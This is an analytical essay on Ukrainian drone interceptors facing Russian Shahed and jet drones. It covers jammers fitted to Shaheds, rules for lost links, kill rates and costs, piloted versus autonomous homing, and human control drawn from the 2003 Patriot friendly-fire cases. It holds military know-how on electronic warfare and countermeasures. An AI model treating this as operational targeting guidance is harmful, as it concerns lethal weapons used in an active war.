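In the clearest documented case of jamming against interceptors, the target itself carries the jammer. On 28 May 2026 Ukraine's first deputy defence minister, Oleksii Vyskub, confirmed that some Shaheds carried jammers at the rear. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* (2026) reports that he declined to call this a "super innovation". In August, Beskrestnov examined one of these jammers from the wreckage of a Geran, and Militarnyi's *Russia Equips Geran Kamikaze Drones with EW Systems to Counter Interceptors* (2026) published the findings.

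The device detects an approaching interceptor's video signal and then transmits noise on the same frequency. Beskrestnov preliminarily estimates that the device is about five times as powerful as the interceptor's video transmitter. On a test bench, the picture vanished about three seconds after the video transmitter came on.

The formula explains why a factor of five could be enough. When the interceptor is close behind the Geran, both are almost equally far from the ground station, so the distances cancel and the jamming arrives five times stronger than the video, whether the station is 5 kilometres away or 20. A directional antenna does not help much, because both signals come from the same direction. For distance alone to make the video as strong as the jamming, the interceptor would have to be less than half as far from the station as the Geran is. If the Geran is 20 kilometres away,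 the interceptor would have to be within about 9 kilometres of the station and therefore at least 11 kilometres from its target, where a clear picture is of little use.

The pilot thus loses the picture in the part of the flight that depends on it most. The bench test did not establish the distance at which the device detects an interceptor, so how much of the approach remains at that point is unknown. In three seconds, an interceptor closes about 100 metres in a chase from behind and about 400 metres head-on.

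Militarnyi lists terminal homing, digital links and unusual video frequencies as possible answers to jamming. Of these, only terminal homing takes the steering away from the pilot. The device Beskrestnov examined works against analogue video.

It is also unclear how many interceptions these jammers have prevented. Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian drones at the Center for Naval Analyses, called the results "mixed so far" in UNITED24 Media's *Russia Upgrades Shahed Drones With EW Systems to Jam Ukrainian Defenses*. He said most attempts had involved light reconnaissance drones and that there were probably too few jammers to make a real difference. He made these comments in May, before Beskrestnov published the August findings.

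### Does jamming force autonomy?

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls the link to a human operator the one critical weakness that today's uncrewed systems share, and says that most of them become "scrap that falls out of the sky" when electronic warfare, terrain or distance cuts that link. It concludes that future drones will need to plan a route, navigate without GPS, find and identify a target, and choose how to strike it. It also says that no one has yet fielded a system that does all of this autonomously.

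The Shaheds over Kyiv support part of this argument. According to Beskrestnov, the city has one dome against satellite navigation and another against radio control, and the drones that still get through are those that guide themselves. Russia responded to jamming by doing without both signals. But Beskrestnov says these drones now hit Kyiv practically "at random". A drone that comes down somewhere in a city can still do harm, as in the attack on Kyiv on 2 December 2026 that killed at least nine people. An interceptor has to be precise to achieve anything, and losing outside signals makes that precision harder to get.

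Remote piloting has also held up better than the argument about jamming suggests. *Ukrainian Armed Forces pilots down first 1,000 Russian drones* reports Wild Hornets' claim that crews flying Stings over its long-distance system have destroyed more than 1,000 drones, including over 600 around Kyiv and over 350 in the Odesa region. The total comes from the manufacturer, and nobody knows how many of the targets carried a jammer. Still, it shows that a pilot's link often lasts until the interceptor reaches its target in these two areas, where crews made most of the interceptions.

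The case for autonomy is strongest for the final approach, where a jammer on the target is most effective, relays and directional antennas give little protection, and a seeker needs no link. The case is much weaker for the choice of target, because an operator can choose from a radar display before the interceptor gets near the jammer, and the order takes only a moment to send. Jamming therefore gives an air force good reason to move from mode 1 to mode 2 or 3, but little reason to move on to mode 4 unless the jamming also covers the launch site or the interceptor has to search for targets far from any ground station.

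Cost may influence the choice more than principle does. F-Drones builds homing into every LITAVR, while cable, multi-element antennas and relay aircraft would each add to the cost of a cheap drone. Homing also helps with video delay and the shortage of pilots, which a better radio would not fix, so an army could want it even without jamming.

### What to do when the link goes

If an interceptor keeps homing after its link fails, the operator can no longer abort the attack. *UAV Traffic Management* (2022), a survey of communication security, describes the same effect in autonomous drones generally.

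Civil drones usually hover, return or land when they lose their link, depending on how their owner set them up. The designer of an interceptor has to choose whether, when it loses its link, it always continues, continues only if it has already locked on to a target the operator confirmed, or breaks off.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 100 interceptors lose their links. Those already locked on hit the right target 70 percent of the time and a wrong object 1 percent of the time. Those that still have to find the target themselves hit it 30 percent of the time and a wrong object 10 percent of the time. The table compares a case in which 60 links fail after lock-on with one in which only 20 do.

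| Rule | Right targets hit, 60 late failures | Wrong objects hit | Right targets hit, 20 late failures | Wrong objects hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 54 | 4.6 | 38 | 8.2 |
| Continue only if locked on | 42 | 0.6 | 14 | 0.2 |
| Break off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The real rates are not public for any of the interceptors described so far, and different rates would change the result. The result also depends on when the links fail. If the targets carry the jammers, most links will fail late, and the middle rule keeps most of the hits while avoiding most of the mistakes. If hills or jammers on the ground cut links early, the same rule loses most of the hits.

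The table understates the drawbacks of breaking off. If interceptors always turned away when they lost their link, Russia could protect a Geran by fitting it with a jammer. Breaking off can also be unsafe. An interceptor that has lost GPS as well may be unable to find its way home, as happened in the drone study that *SoK* describes, and it may come down with its explosive charge on board.

If an interceptor continues its attack after losing its link, the operator gives up little control in the last moments of a head-on approach, but much more in a slow chase or with kilometres still to fly. A sensible rule could therefore allow it to continue only for a limited time or distance. The rule would also have to prevent the seeker from picking a new target if it loses the original after the link fails, since nobody could confirm the new one. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons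 places a similar restriction on semi-autonomous weapons that lose communications.

Any such rule also has to define a lost link. The ground-attack drone in the intercepted footage lost its signal several times before its final attack. An interceptor that broke off at the first brief loss of signal would abandon many good attacks, but one that waited a second to confirm the loss would get another 135 metres closer to a Shahed in a head-on approach.

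Better radios can reduce the trade-off. An abort command is a short message, so a radio can use far more repetition and spectrum spreading to send it than to send video. The command might get through jamming that has already cut off the video, so the operator could still abort after a warning from the command post.

### What homing does not resist

Cloud and fog keep a seeker from seeing its target, much as they do a pilot. An interceptor with homing can fly through heavy jamming on a clear night but fail in fog even without jamming.

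Watling says low interceptions are harder partly because of background clutter. Russia's return to low flying therefore hinders the seeker as well as the radar, even if its main purpose was to exploit Ukraine's smaller number of machine-gun teams.

Paint reduces a drone's contrast, but thermal cameras can still pick up the heat of its engine. CSIS reports that black Gerans began to appear in November 2023, and that one of the two factories at first painted only the undersides, the part that people on the ground see.

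Decoys mainly interfere with an earlier step. They resemble Shaheds on radar, but crews can tell them apart by sound or sight when they come closer, a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman says in Ukrinform's *Russia upgrades Shahed drones with new tech, EW protection*. A pilot in mode 1 or an operator in mode 2 sees the target up close before committing to the attack, though the view may not reveal much at night. In mode 3 the operator has only the radar track, so the interceptor may fly all the way to a decoy. Whether it then attacks depends on how well the software can distinguish between types of drone. Hitting a decoy is not always a waste, because some Gerbera decoys carry small attack drones.

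Lange thinks recognition is easier in the air than on the ground, because the sky is less complex and Russia's centralised procurement produces only a few types of drone for the software to recognise. That advantage lasts as long as the types stay the same. The Geran-5 replaces the triangular wing with a shape closer to that of a cruise missile, so software trained only on the older outline might not recognise it until developers collected new pictures and retrained it.

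## What combat results show about piloted and self-guiding interceptors

No published combat figures compare piloted interceptors with self-guiding ones under the same conditions. Ukrainian officials break down their results by month, region and type of target, but not by whether a pilot or software steered the interceptor in its final approach. Their totals show how much interceptors achieve overall, and reports from makers and crews give a rough idea of how much of the steering is automated.

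### How many drones interceptors destroy

Interceptors made 9 of the 16 Shahed kills by Ukraine's 7th Air Assault Corps in September 2025, when they had only just reached its area, according to the corps' *50% More Shahed Drones Shot Down in the Corps' Area of Responsibility* (2025). The national share was lower, at 30 percent of all aerial targets destroyed by the end of the following winter, according to Colonel Yurii Cherevashenko, an Air Force commander quoted in Romanenko's *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (2026). Around Kyiv, interceptors made more than 70 percent of the Shahed kills in February 2026, Ukrinform's *Interceptor drones shot down over 70% of Shahed drones over Kyiv* reports. The two winter figures are compatible because the Kyiv figure covers a single area and only Shahed-type drones.

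Fedorov said in May that interceptors' share of Shahed kills had doubled in four months (Ukrinform, *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months*). Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, credited interceptors with most of the Shaheds and other air attack weapons that Ukraine was stopping (Defence Blog, *Ukraine's small air defense network downs 3,500 drones in May*, 2026).

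Figures from November allow a rough estimate of interceptors' share of drone kills. The manufacturer General Cherry says its Bullet interceptor destroyed 1,200 Shaheds in a month and reached a 36.75 percent share among anti-Shahed interceptors (Militarnyi, *Over the Past Month, 1,200 Shaheds Were Shot Down Over Ukraine*, 2026). If that is a share of kills, all such interceptors together destroyed about 3,300. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) counts 5,284 drones downed in November from the Air Force's daily reports, so interceptors would have made roughly 60 percent of the kills. But the company may have meant a share of purchases, and its month may not match the calendar month.

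Totals can differ widely depending on which drones they include. Fedorov said interceptors destroyed over 33,000 drones in March, twice as many as in February, which implies a February total of about 16,500. Syrskyi's figure for February was just over 1,500. David Kirichenko, writing for the think-tank CEPA, explains that Fedorov's count includes drones destroyed along the front line, where both armies fly thousands of small ones.

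### How many launches a kill takes

Syrskyi's February count is the most useful because it includes the number of flights. Interceptors flew 6,300 sorties that month, according to Euromaidan Press' *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (2026). That is about four sorties per kill, or a success rate of 24 percent.

Other sources give much higher rates. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) puts "mission success" above 60 percent without defining the term. Hulk's crew, which flies the Sting by hand, told Litnarovych that about 95 percent of its sorties succeed. The crew also said it loses at most one drone in ten, so 95 percent is probably a loose estimate.

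The official figures may differ because they count different flights. Some interceptors never find their target and fly home. If 60 percent of those that attack destroy the target, and 24 percent of all sorties end in a kill, then only 40 percent of sorties reach the attack, and the rest fail during the search or mid-course flight, where terminal homing cannot help.

| Reported result | Period | Source | What counts as success |
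|---|---|---|---|
| 24% of sorties | February 2026 | Syrskyi, in Euromaidan Press | A Russian drone of any type destroyed |
| Over 60% of missions | 2025 | National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine | Not defined |
| About 95% of sorties | Up to April 2026 | One Sting crew, in Litnarovych | The crew's own estimate |
| About 5 interceptors per Shahed | Up to June 2026 | Lange, from informal sources | Not defined |
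| 95% hit rate for Merops | Up to June 2026 | DroneXL | Not defined |

Results also vary greatly between crews. Of more than 300 Air Force interceptor crews analyzed, 170 had not shot down a single attack drone in 2026, according to Delo.ua's *Понад половина перевірених екіпажів дронів-перехоплювачів не збили жодної цілі у 2026 році* (2026). Some of these crews may lack skill, but others may be stationed where few Shaheds pass or where the radar data is poor. Hulk's results are therefore weak evidence of what an average crew can do.

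### What a kill costs, in money and people

DroneXL reports that the piloted P1-SUN costs about $1,000 and MaXon's self-guiding interceptor about $3,500. At February's success rate, a kill with the P1-SUN would cost about $4,200 if every sortie used up an interceptor. MaXon's interceptor would have to succeed in 83 percent of its flights to match that. The cost per kill is lower for any interceptor that can land and fly again. Ukraine's security council says a kill by an interceptor costs less than 4 percent as much as a kill by a Western missile, so a considerably more expensive interceptor could still be cheaper per kill than a missile.

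Ukraine seems to have a greater shortage of crews than of interceptors. Units received more than 1,500 interceptors a day in December and January, or over 40,000 a month, according to Air Force Times (2026). The 6,300 sorties Syrskyi reported for February used at most about a sixth of that number, although many of the rest probably went to units at the front. Cherevashenko said production was not a problem and staffing was the biggest challenge. SkyFall's head of autonomy told the New York Times much the same about trained pilots. Paying an extra $2,500 per aircraft to save pilots' time may therefore be worthwhile, even if the interceptor hits no more often.

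### How common each method is

In October 2026, van Hamersveld and colleagues at Delft wrote that current interceptors are "mostly manually controlled during terminal guidance". They attribute this to older steering rules, which need an unbroken view of the target and work poorly when it manoeuvres. Heiner Philipp, an engineer with the group Technology United for Ukraine, told CEPA in April that pilots fly most interceptors by hand. Yet F-Drones has fitted homing to every LITAVR interceptor since March, and Lange wrote in June that interceptor makers had widely adopted homing.

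Both accounts can be true, because the makers describe the interceptors they ship and the others describe how crews use them. SkyFall offers homing, but software had assisted only "dozens" of its strikes by June, while its interceptions number in the "thousands". If "dozens" means 24 to 99 and "thousands" means 2,000 to 9,999, software assisted 0.2 to 5 percent of the interceptions. Older aircraft without homing also stay in stock after a maker changes what it produces, and many newer ones let the pilot choose whether to use homing. The Angel Spire interceptor, for example, has both manual and semi-automatic target acquisition, according to Butterworth-Hayes's directory.

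Piloting to impact was therefore almost certainly the usual method until mid-2026. Homing has probably become more common since then. SkyFall has released the P1-SUN Long, which can detect a target up to 800 metres away and attacks it once the operator confirms, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils long-range AI interceptor drone, NYT reports* (2026). The Delft researchers give no count to support "mostly", and no maker has published the share of its recent kills that used homing, so it is unclear whether piloting to impact still accounted for most kills in December 2026.

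### Whether homing hits more often

Watling's RUSI article gives no figure for how much homing improves Octopus's chance of a hit. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* says that autonomous navigation makes drone strikes three to four times more likely to succeed, but this covers drone strikes in general, most of which are against ground targets, often through heavy jamming. An increase that large is impossible from a starting rate of 95 percent, or even from the security council's 60 percent, because doubling 60 percent would already exceed 100 percent.

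The two highest figures for interceptors point to no difference at all, since Hulk's crew claims 95 percent by hand and Merops has a reported 95 percent with homing. But these come from different crews, targets and places. Any of the following could create a gap between the two methods, or hide one:

- *Pilot skill.* Makers are likely to test new software with good crews, who would also do well by hand. An average crew might gain much more from homing than Hulk's would.
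- *Weather.* A unit that launches only on clear nights will have a better record than one that has to try in cloud.
- *Radar support.* MaXon's interceptor can fly only where it gets good tracking data, which would help a pilot too.
- *Target type.* Jet-powered drones are much harder to stop, and makers promote homing partly as an answer to them.

A difference in the mix of targets can by itself reverse a comparison of overall hit rates. In a made-up example, pilots attack 90 Shaheds and 10 jet-powered drones, and hit 60 percent of the Shaheds and 20 percent of the jets. Software attacks 20 Shaheds and 80 jets, and hits 70 percent of the Shaheds and 30 percent of the jets. Software does better against both types, but its overall hit rate is 38 percent, while the pilots' is 56 percent.

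A fair test would use one type of interceptor and randomly assign, before each launch, whether the pilot may switch on homing. It would need about 350 attacks in each group to distinguish a 60 percent hit rate from a 70 percent one with reasonable confidence. Ukraine flies enough sorties to collect that data within weeks. SkyFall's dozens of assisted strikes would be too few even if the company published the misses.

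### Mass attacks

The case for automation depends more on how many drones arrive together than on accuracy. Russia launched 982 drones and missiles in 24 hours on 23 and 24 March 2026. That averages about seven every ten minutes across the whole country, but attack drones come in groups along a few routes.

Suppose ten crews face such a group for ten minutes, and each attempt takes five minutes from launch to impact. This is realistic for a good crew, since Hulk's 17 kills in an hour and a half average about one every five minutes. A pilot who flies each attempt to the end can make two, so the ten crews make 20. If software frees the operator after one minute, each operator can start ten attempts.

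| | Attempts started in ten minutes | Attempts finished in ten minutes | Interceptors in the air at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot flies the whole attempt | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Software frees the operator after one minute | 100 | 60 | 50 |

If both succeeded at February's rate of 24 percent, the pilots would destroy about 5 drones and the software about 24, some of them after the ten minutes were up. If the software succeeded only a fifth as often as the pilots, it would still destroy about as many drones as they did, but it would use five times as many interceptors.

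Terminal homing alone provides little of this gain, because in control mode 2 the software steers for about a minute at most. Freeing the operator after the first of five minutes requires control mode 3. SkyFall hopes to eventually have one pilot oversee several interceptions at once.

If radio congestion allows only the six to eight aircraft per area that Bower and Martire reported, ten crews covering two areas could keep 12 to 16 interceptors in the air at once. They could then make 24 to 32 attempts in ten minutes, instead of 100. Interceptors that don't need constant video could raise that limit. To make 100 attempts, the crews would also need 100 interceptors ready to launch and a radar that could track all of them and their targets.

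In April 2026, Bower and Martire called push-button interception "currently economically and operationally divorced from reality", because it needs costly radars, cameras and computers as well as AI models that often malfunction. Two months later, MaXon's interceptor made its first confirmed kills with two button presses. Its price resolves part of their objection about cost. But it still needs good radar, and several kills of single targets do not show that the method works against a large group.

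Putting more interceptors in one place may not help either. Watling points out that cheap interceptors have such short ranges that an attacker can fly around them. Ukraine copes by shooting down some of each group of attacking drones at a time, over hundreds of kilometres. A small country without that much territory would have to stop more drones at once, so it would have a stronger reason to automate.

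### Jet-powered drones

*A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July. Owl Insight counts 2,809 in November, 44 percent of all attack drones and decoys launched. The jet-powered models are the Geran-3, Geran-4 and Geran-5. The Geran-4 can reach 500 km/h, and *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving* (Altman, 2026) reports that it uses altitude as well as speed to evade cheap interceptors.

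Ukraine stops a smaller share of jet drones than of other drones, but the gap has narrowed. The first row below comes from a September report by UNN, the second from the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026), and the last from h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). The November rates are calculated from Owl Insight's counts.

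| Period in 2026 | Jet-powered drones stopped | Other drones stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Late September | About 55% | Not given |
| October | 66% | 89% |
| November | 73% | 89% |
| 22–28 November | 77% | 91% |

These rates cover every kind of air defence, and some of them include drones that Ukraine jammed. UNN's headline credits interceptors with the September figure, but its summary gives it as the result for Ukraine as a whole. Murdoch (2026), in *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones*, lists F-16 and Mirage fighters and mobile fire groups alongside interceptors. Results also vary from one attack to the next, and NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026) reports a rate on 30 September far above that month's average. Air defence has improved, but nobody has shown how much of the improvement comes from interceptors, let alone from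 homing.

Ukraine shot down 77 percent of Russia's jet-powered Shaheds in the last full week of November, but they still made up most of the drones that got past its defences. That week, 255 jets got through, compared with roughly 70 other drones (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*).

A few interceptors have caught jet drones, some with homing and some without. By April, Hulk's crew had brought down at least one with a hand-flown Sting. *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production* (Katola, 2026) reports that a faster version, the Sting S, had made its first jet kills by September and was moving towards mass production. *A hobby computer, a cheap airframe, and a Russian jet drone* (Zoria, 2026) describes how Zirka caught a jet drone in the autumn with software steering. Both methods can work, but these cases don't give a success rate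 because makers rarely publish their misses.

### Limits that guidance cannot remove

Many specialists think speed and endurance limit interceptors more than steering does. In March, DroneXL (2026) put the top speed of current interceptors at about 350 km/h and that of jet-powered drones at 400 to 500 km/h. Van Hamersveld and colleagues say quadcopters can reach only low, nearby targets because of their short flight time. Vitaliy Goncharuk, former chair of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told CEPA that stopping the jet-powered drones will mainly require cheap short-range missiles, and perhaps lasers later.

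Watling adds that the jets pass through an interceptor's range before it can climb to their height. One early interceptor in Butterworth-Hayes's directory climbs a kilometre in 23 seconds. If it could sustain that rate, it would need 92 seconds to reach 4 kilometres. In that time, a Shahed flies 4.7 kilometres and a jet at 400 km/h flies 10.2 kilometres.

The crew also has less time to intercept the jet. If radar detects the target 30 kilometres away (an assumed distance), a Shahed takes almost ten minutes to arrive and the jet takes four and a half. A crew that needs five minutes per attempt has time for nearly two attempts at the Shahed but not quite one at the jet. Software that launches the interceptor as soon as radar detects a target could save some of this time, but the interceptor would still take as long to climb.

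Still, homing may let a slower interceptor catch a faster jet drone, as long as it starts in the right place. It could make a head-on approach practical where a pilot has too little time to steer.

Developers are also trying to make interceptors faster. General Cherry and the company STRIX have built a boosted Bullet that approaches 500 km/h, although Lange doubts that it will catch the Geran-4. *Ukrainian companies developing jet-powered interceptor UAVs* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that at least two Ukrainian companies were testing jet-powered interceptors in June. One had already shot down a Geran, but not a jet-powered one. In *Credit to the Russians, they know how to scale* (Mukhina, 2026), a Ukrainian military representative said that by September such interceptors had tested well but still needed to be mass-produced. The maker of the British Skyhammer told Janes that it flies at up to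 700 km/h and guides itself using track data from the command system.

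## Who decides to strike under each kind of control

Even when an interceptor guides itself, a strike depends on four decisions that people make or leave to software: whether the object is hostile, whether to attack it now, whether to continue the attack, and whether to detonate the warhead. In a piloted interception, one crew may make nearly all of them. In a homing interception, several people and programs make them, sometimes minutes apart, so a person may have chosen the target even if nobody could have stopped the explosion.

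| Decision | 1. Piloted to impact | 2. Locked by the operator | 3. Assigned by the operator | 4. Selected by the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object is hostile | Command post, from radar, over minutes; the pilot can check on video for seconds | Command post, from radar, over minutes; the operator can check on video before lock-on | Operator and command post, from radar, over minutes | Software, from its sensors, under a rule that people set in advance |
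| Attack now | Pilot, on video | Operator, on video | Operator, on a radar or map display, often minutes before impact | Software |
| Continue | Pilot, until about the last second | Operator, by not aborting, for about ten seconds to a minute | Operator, by not aborting, for minutes but perhaps without video | Supervisor, if there is one |
| Explode | Pilot, or contact | Pilot, contact or software | Contact or software | Contact or software |

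Even in mode 1, the pilot mostly relies on the command post's judgement that the object is hostile, and may have only a few seconds of video to notice a mistake. The pilot has more power over whether the attack continues, because an interceptor that is not yet on a collision course will miss if nobody steers it.

In mode 2, an attack usually ends if the operator does nothing, but once the operator has ordered lock-on, doing nothing lets it continue. SkyFall's second button delays this change until the operator has seen which object the software is following.

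The operator in mode 3 has minutes to study a radar track, but has to approve a strike that will happen away from the target's current position. A Shahed covers about 20 kilometres in the 400 seconds that MaXon's interceptor would need to fly 25 kilometres. If the Shahed turns during that time, the interception may take place over a town that the operator never considered.

The operator may also be choosing from a list that software has drawn up. CSIS argues that the decision to use lethal force can lie in the software that assigns targets, not only in the aircraft that attacks them. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) warns that the way such software presents its recommendations can lead people to take them for granted. If an operator accepts every pairing of track and interceptor that the software suggests, nominal mode 3 control is close to mode 4 in practice.

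In mode 4, people still decide which class of objects the software may attack. A commander might permit attacks on any Shahed-shaped aircraft within a certain area until dawn. Even after spending days on that rule, the commander would know nothing about the particular aircraft that the software later attacks.

### The case that homing on drones raises little concern

Many objections to autonomous weapons are about machines that kill people, but an interceptor's usual target carries no one. The interception is defensive because the target is on its way to destroy something. It takes place in a limited area and must end within minutes, before the interceptor's battery runs out. In modes 2 and 3, a human also chooses the target. If all of this holds, software that steers the last few hundred metres seems hardly more troubling than an ordinary heat-seeking missile.

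Wood and colleagues come close to this view. They discuss "last mile" autonomy, meaning weapons that finish an attack within limits set by people or after losing their link. They conclude that the problems of such weapons will generally be limited to reliability, predictability and mistaken targets. But if a weapon mistakes its target, the rest of the argument may fail, because no human chose the new target, which may have a crew and no hostile purpose.

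During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an American Patriot battery fired at it. Hawley (2017) reports in *Patriot Wars* that the Patriot missile switched on its own seeker near the end of its flight and found a US Navy F/A-18 fighter instead. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of air defence systems. The Delft interceptor also followed the wrong target when it chased a bird or a passing aircraft, but it caused no harm.

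The human's choice of target is also less clear when the target is a group. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The same question would arise if an interceptor were assigned to a group of Gerans that then split up.

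Software can limit the seeker to a small area, one type of aircraft and a few seconds of searching. These limits make a wrong choice less likely, but more real targets will escape. A limit on area alone would not have saved the F/A-18, because it was close to where the missile was searching.

#### Other aircraft in the same sky

A Shahed has no crew, but Ukraine also sends crewed F-16 and Mirage fighters after Russian drones. Mistaking a friendly drone for the target is less serious than mistaking one of these fighters for it. In early 2024 a German warship fired two missiles at an American MQ-9 drone over the Red Sea, and both missed (Sprenger, 2024, *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate*). A hit would have destroyed an expensive aircraft, but no one was on board.

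The danger to crews depends heavily on how many friendly aircraft are flying for each hostile one. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 9 engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, during which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. A defence system that mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would have raised about four false alarms in that time, alongside the nine correct alarms.

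Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights in 2022 and faces thousands of attack drones a month, so a far smaller share of the aircraft it tracks have people on board. An interceptor guarding a working airport in Belgium, one of the countries that received BLAZE, would face conditions closer to those in Iraq. A good safety record in Ukraine would therefore be weak evidence that the same software is safe in Belgium.

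#### Debris and the cost of holding fire

Even when an interceptor hits the right drone, the wreck keeps moving forward as it falls and can kill people on the ground. Without air resistance, the remains of a Shahed hit at 4,000 metres would fall for about 29 seconds and land 1.5 kilometres further on. From 1,000 metres, they would land about 730 metres further on. Air resistance shortens these distances, and wind carries the lighter pieces sideways. A crew that hits a Shahed just before it reaches a village may therefore drop the wreck on the village, so it makes sense that Hulk waits until the Shahed has passed. Software could follow the same rule if it had a map of inhabited places and could delay the attack.

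Over a large city there may be no safe place for the wreck to fall, but letting the drone through can be worse than shooting it down, as the deaths in Kyiv on 2 December show. Hesitation has also led to soldiers' deaths. In January 2024 an enemy drone killed American troops at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. Preliminary reports suggested that the defenders may have mistaken it for an American drone returning to base, according to *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024).

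A simple calculation shows how sure a crew needs to be, leaving debris aside. Let *q* be the chance that the object is a friendly aircraft, *F* the number of people who would die if the crew shot that aircraft down, and *H* the average number who die when a hostile drone gets through. Attacking costs fewer lives on average if

q·F < (1 − q)·H

If *F* is 2 and *H* is 0.1, attacking is better as long as the chance that the aircraft is friendly is below about 4.8 percent. If another crew further along the route has an even chance of stopping the drone, *H* falls to 0.05 and the limit to 2.4 percent. The interceptor's hit rate doesn't affect the limit, because a miss spares friendly and hostile aircraft alike. If the crew's only doubt is whether the object is a friendly drone, *F* is close to zero and they can accept far more uncertainty.

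This is a good reason to intercept, and often to use homing if homing hits more drones. It is also why a crew with other defences behind it should be more willing to abort than one protecting the last few kilometres before a city.

#### The same software against people

A weapon aimed at people can use much the same steering software as an interceptor. The interceptor maker TAF Industries also offers a "Last Mile module" for drones, and Wood and colleagues quote the company's promise of "precise targeting even if communication is lost". A ground-attack drone's target may be a vehicle with people inside, and the attack may be part of an offensive. According to Just Security, Russia's V2U attack drone can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator.

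Wood and colleagues argue that people should judge each type of military AI separately, because criticisms of one often do not apply to another. That is reasonable for an air force deciding whether to use LITAVR against Shaheds, but the argument is less conclusive for a government deciding whether to fund or export the technology. The tracking software, production lines and crews' experience carry over to drones that target soldiers, even though pictures of Shaheds do not.

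### Does a pilot guarantee control?

Keeping a pilot in control until impact would avoid some of these problems, but people misidentify targets too. CNA (2018), an American defence research organisation, describes coalition forces mistaking girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and a sniper mistaking a farmer in a ditch for a combatant. Friendly fire caused 17 percent of American casualties in the main fighting in Iraq in 2003. CNA concludes that a human decision at the trigger will not eliminate the risk to civilians. It found that moving some critical tasks to an earlier stage worked better, which left operators with fewer decisions to make under pressure. On that reasoning, a careful choice on a good radar display could be safer than a pilot's glance at a blurred thermal image.

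#### The Tornado

The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show that a crew can approve a strike without really judging it. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Airbus's Bird of Prey offers a similar choice of modes.

On the night of 22 March, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars, was coming straight at them. The system sent an electronic query asking the aircraft to identify itself and got no answer, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

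The symbol was wrong because the software's criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, including types that Iraq was not known to have, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The aircraft's identification system had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not show. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had limited information about the surrounding airspace.

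The investigators believed that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the system would have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed. But the army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

#### The F/A-18

After this, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby. When the false missile track appeared, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. In automatic mode, this was in effect an order to fire, and the first available launcher fired a missile. The standby arrangement had put a human in the loop, but the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure, and so released a missile without deciding to attack.

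#### What the inquiries found

US Central Command found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the crew's training, the identification procedures and the aircraft's route. In the F/A-18 case, an investigation attributed the pilot's death to operators at two Patriot batteries, according to a 2004 press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. An Army board also recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the missile after launch. Hawley considers this unfair because the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged.

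The Defense Science Board gave more weight to Patriot's design. The system's operating procedure was largely automatic, which suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, and the board called for more operator control. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied.

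Hawley doubts that giving operators more authority is enough. He writes that the military's requirement for "positive human control" could mean "not much more than having a warm body at the system's control station". People are poor at watching an automatic system for hours and then stepping in correctly within a minute. Yet he accepts highly automated defence against a mass attack, where operators would be overwhelmed if they had to approve each shot. His conditions are that users accept that the system can be wrong, learn from experience when to trust it, and train on difficult cases.

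#### Approval by reflex

An interceptor operator in mode 2 could fall into the same habit. An operator who confirms a highlighted target when it is only a pixel or two wide is mostly approving the software's judgement. Doing so usually causes no mistakes, which reinforces the habit. If one highlight in 100 is wrong, an operator who approves 20 in a night without looking has an 82 percent chance of making no mistake.

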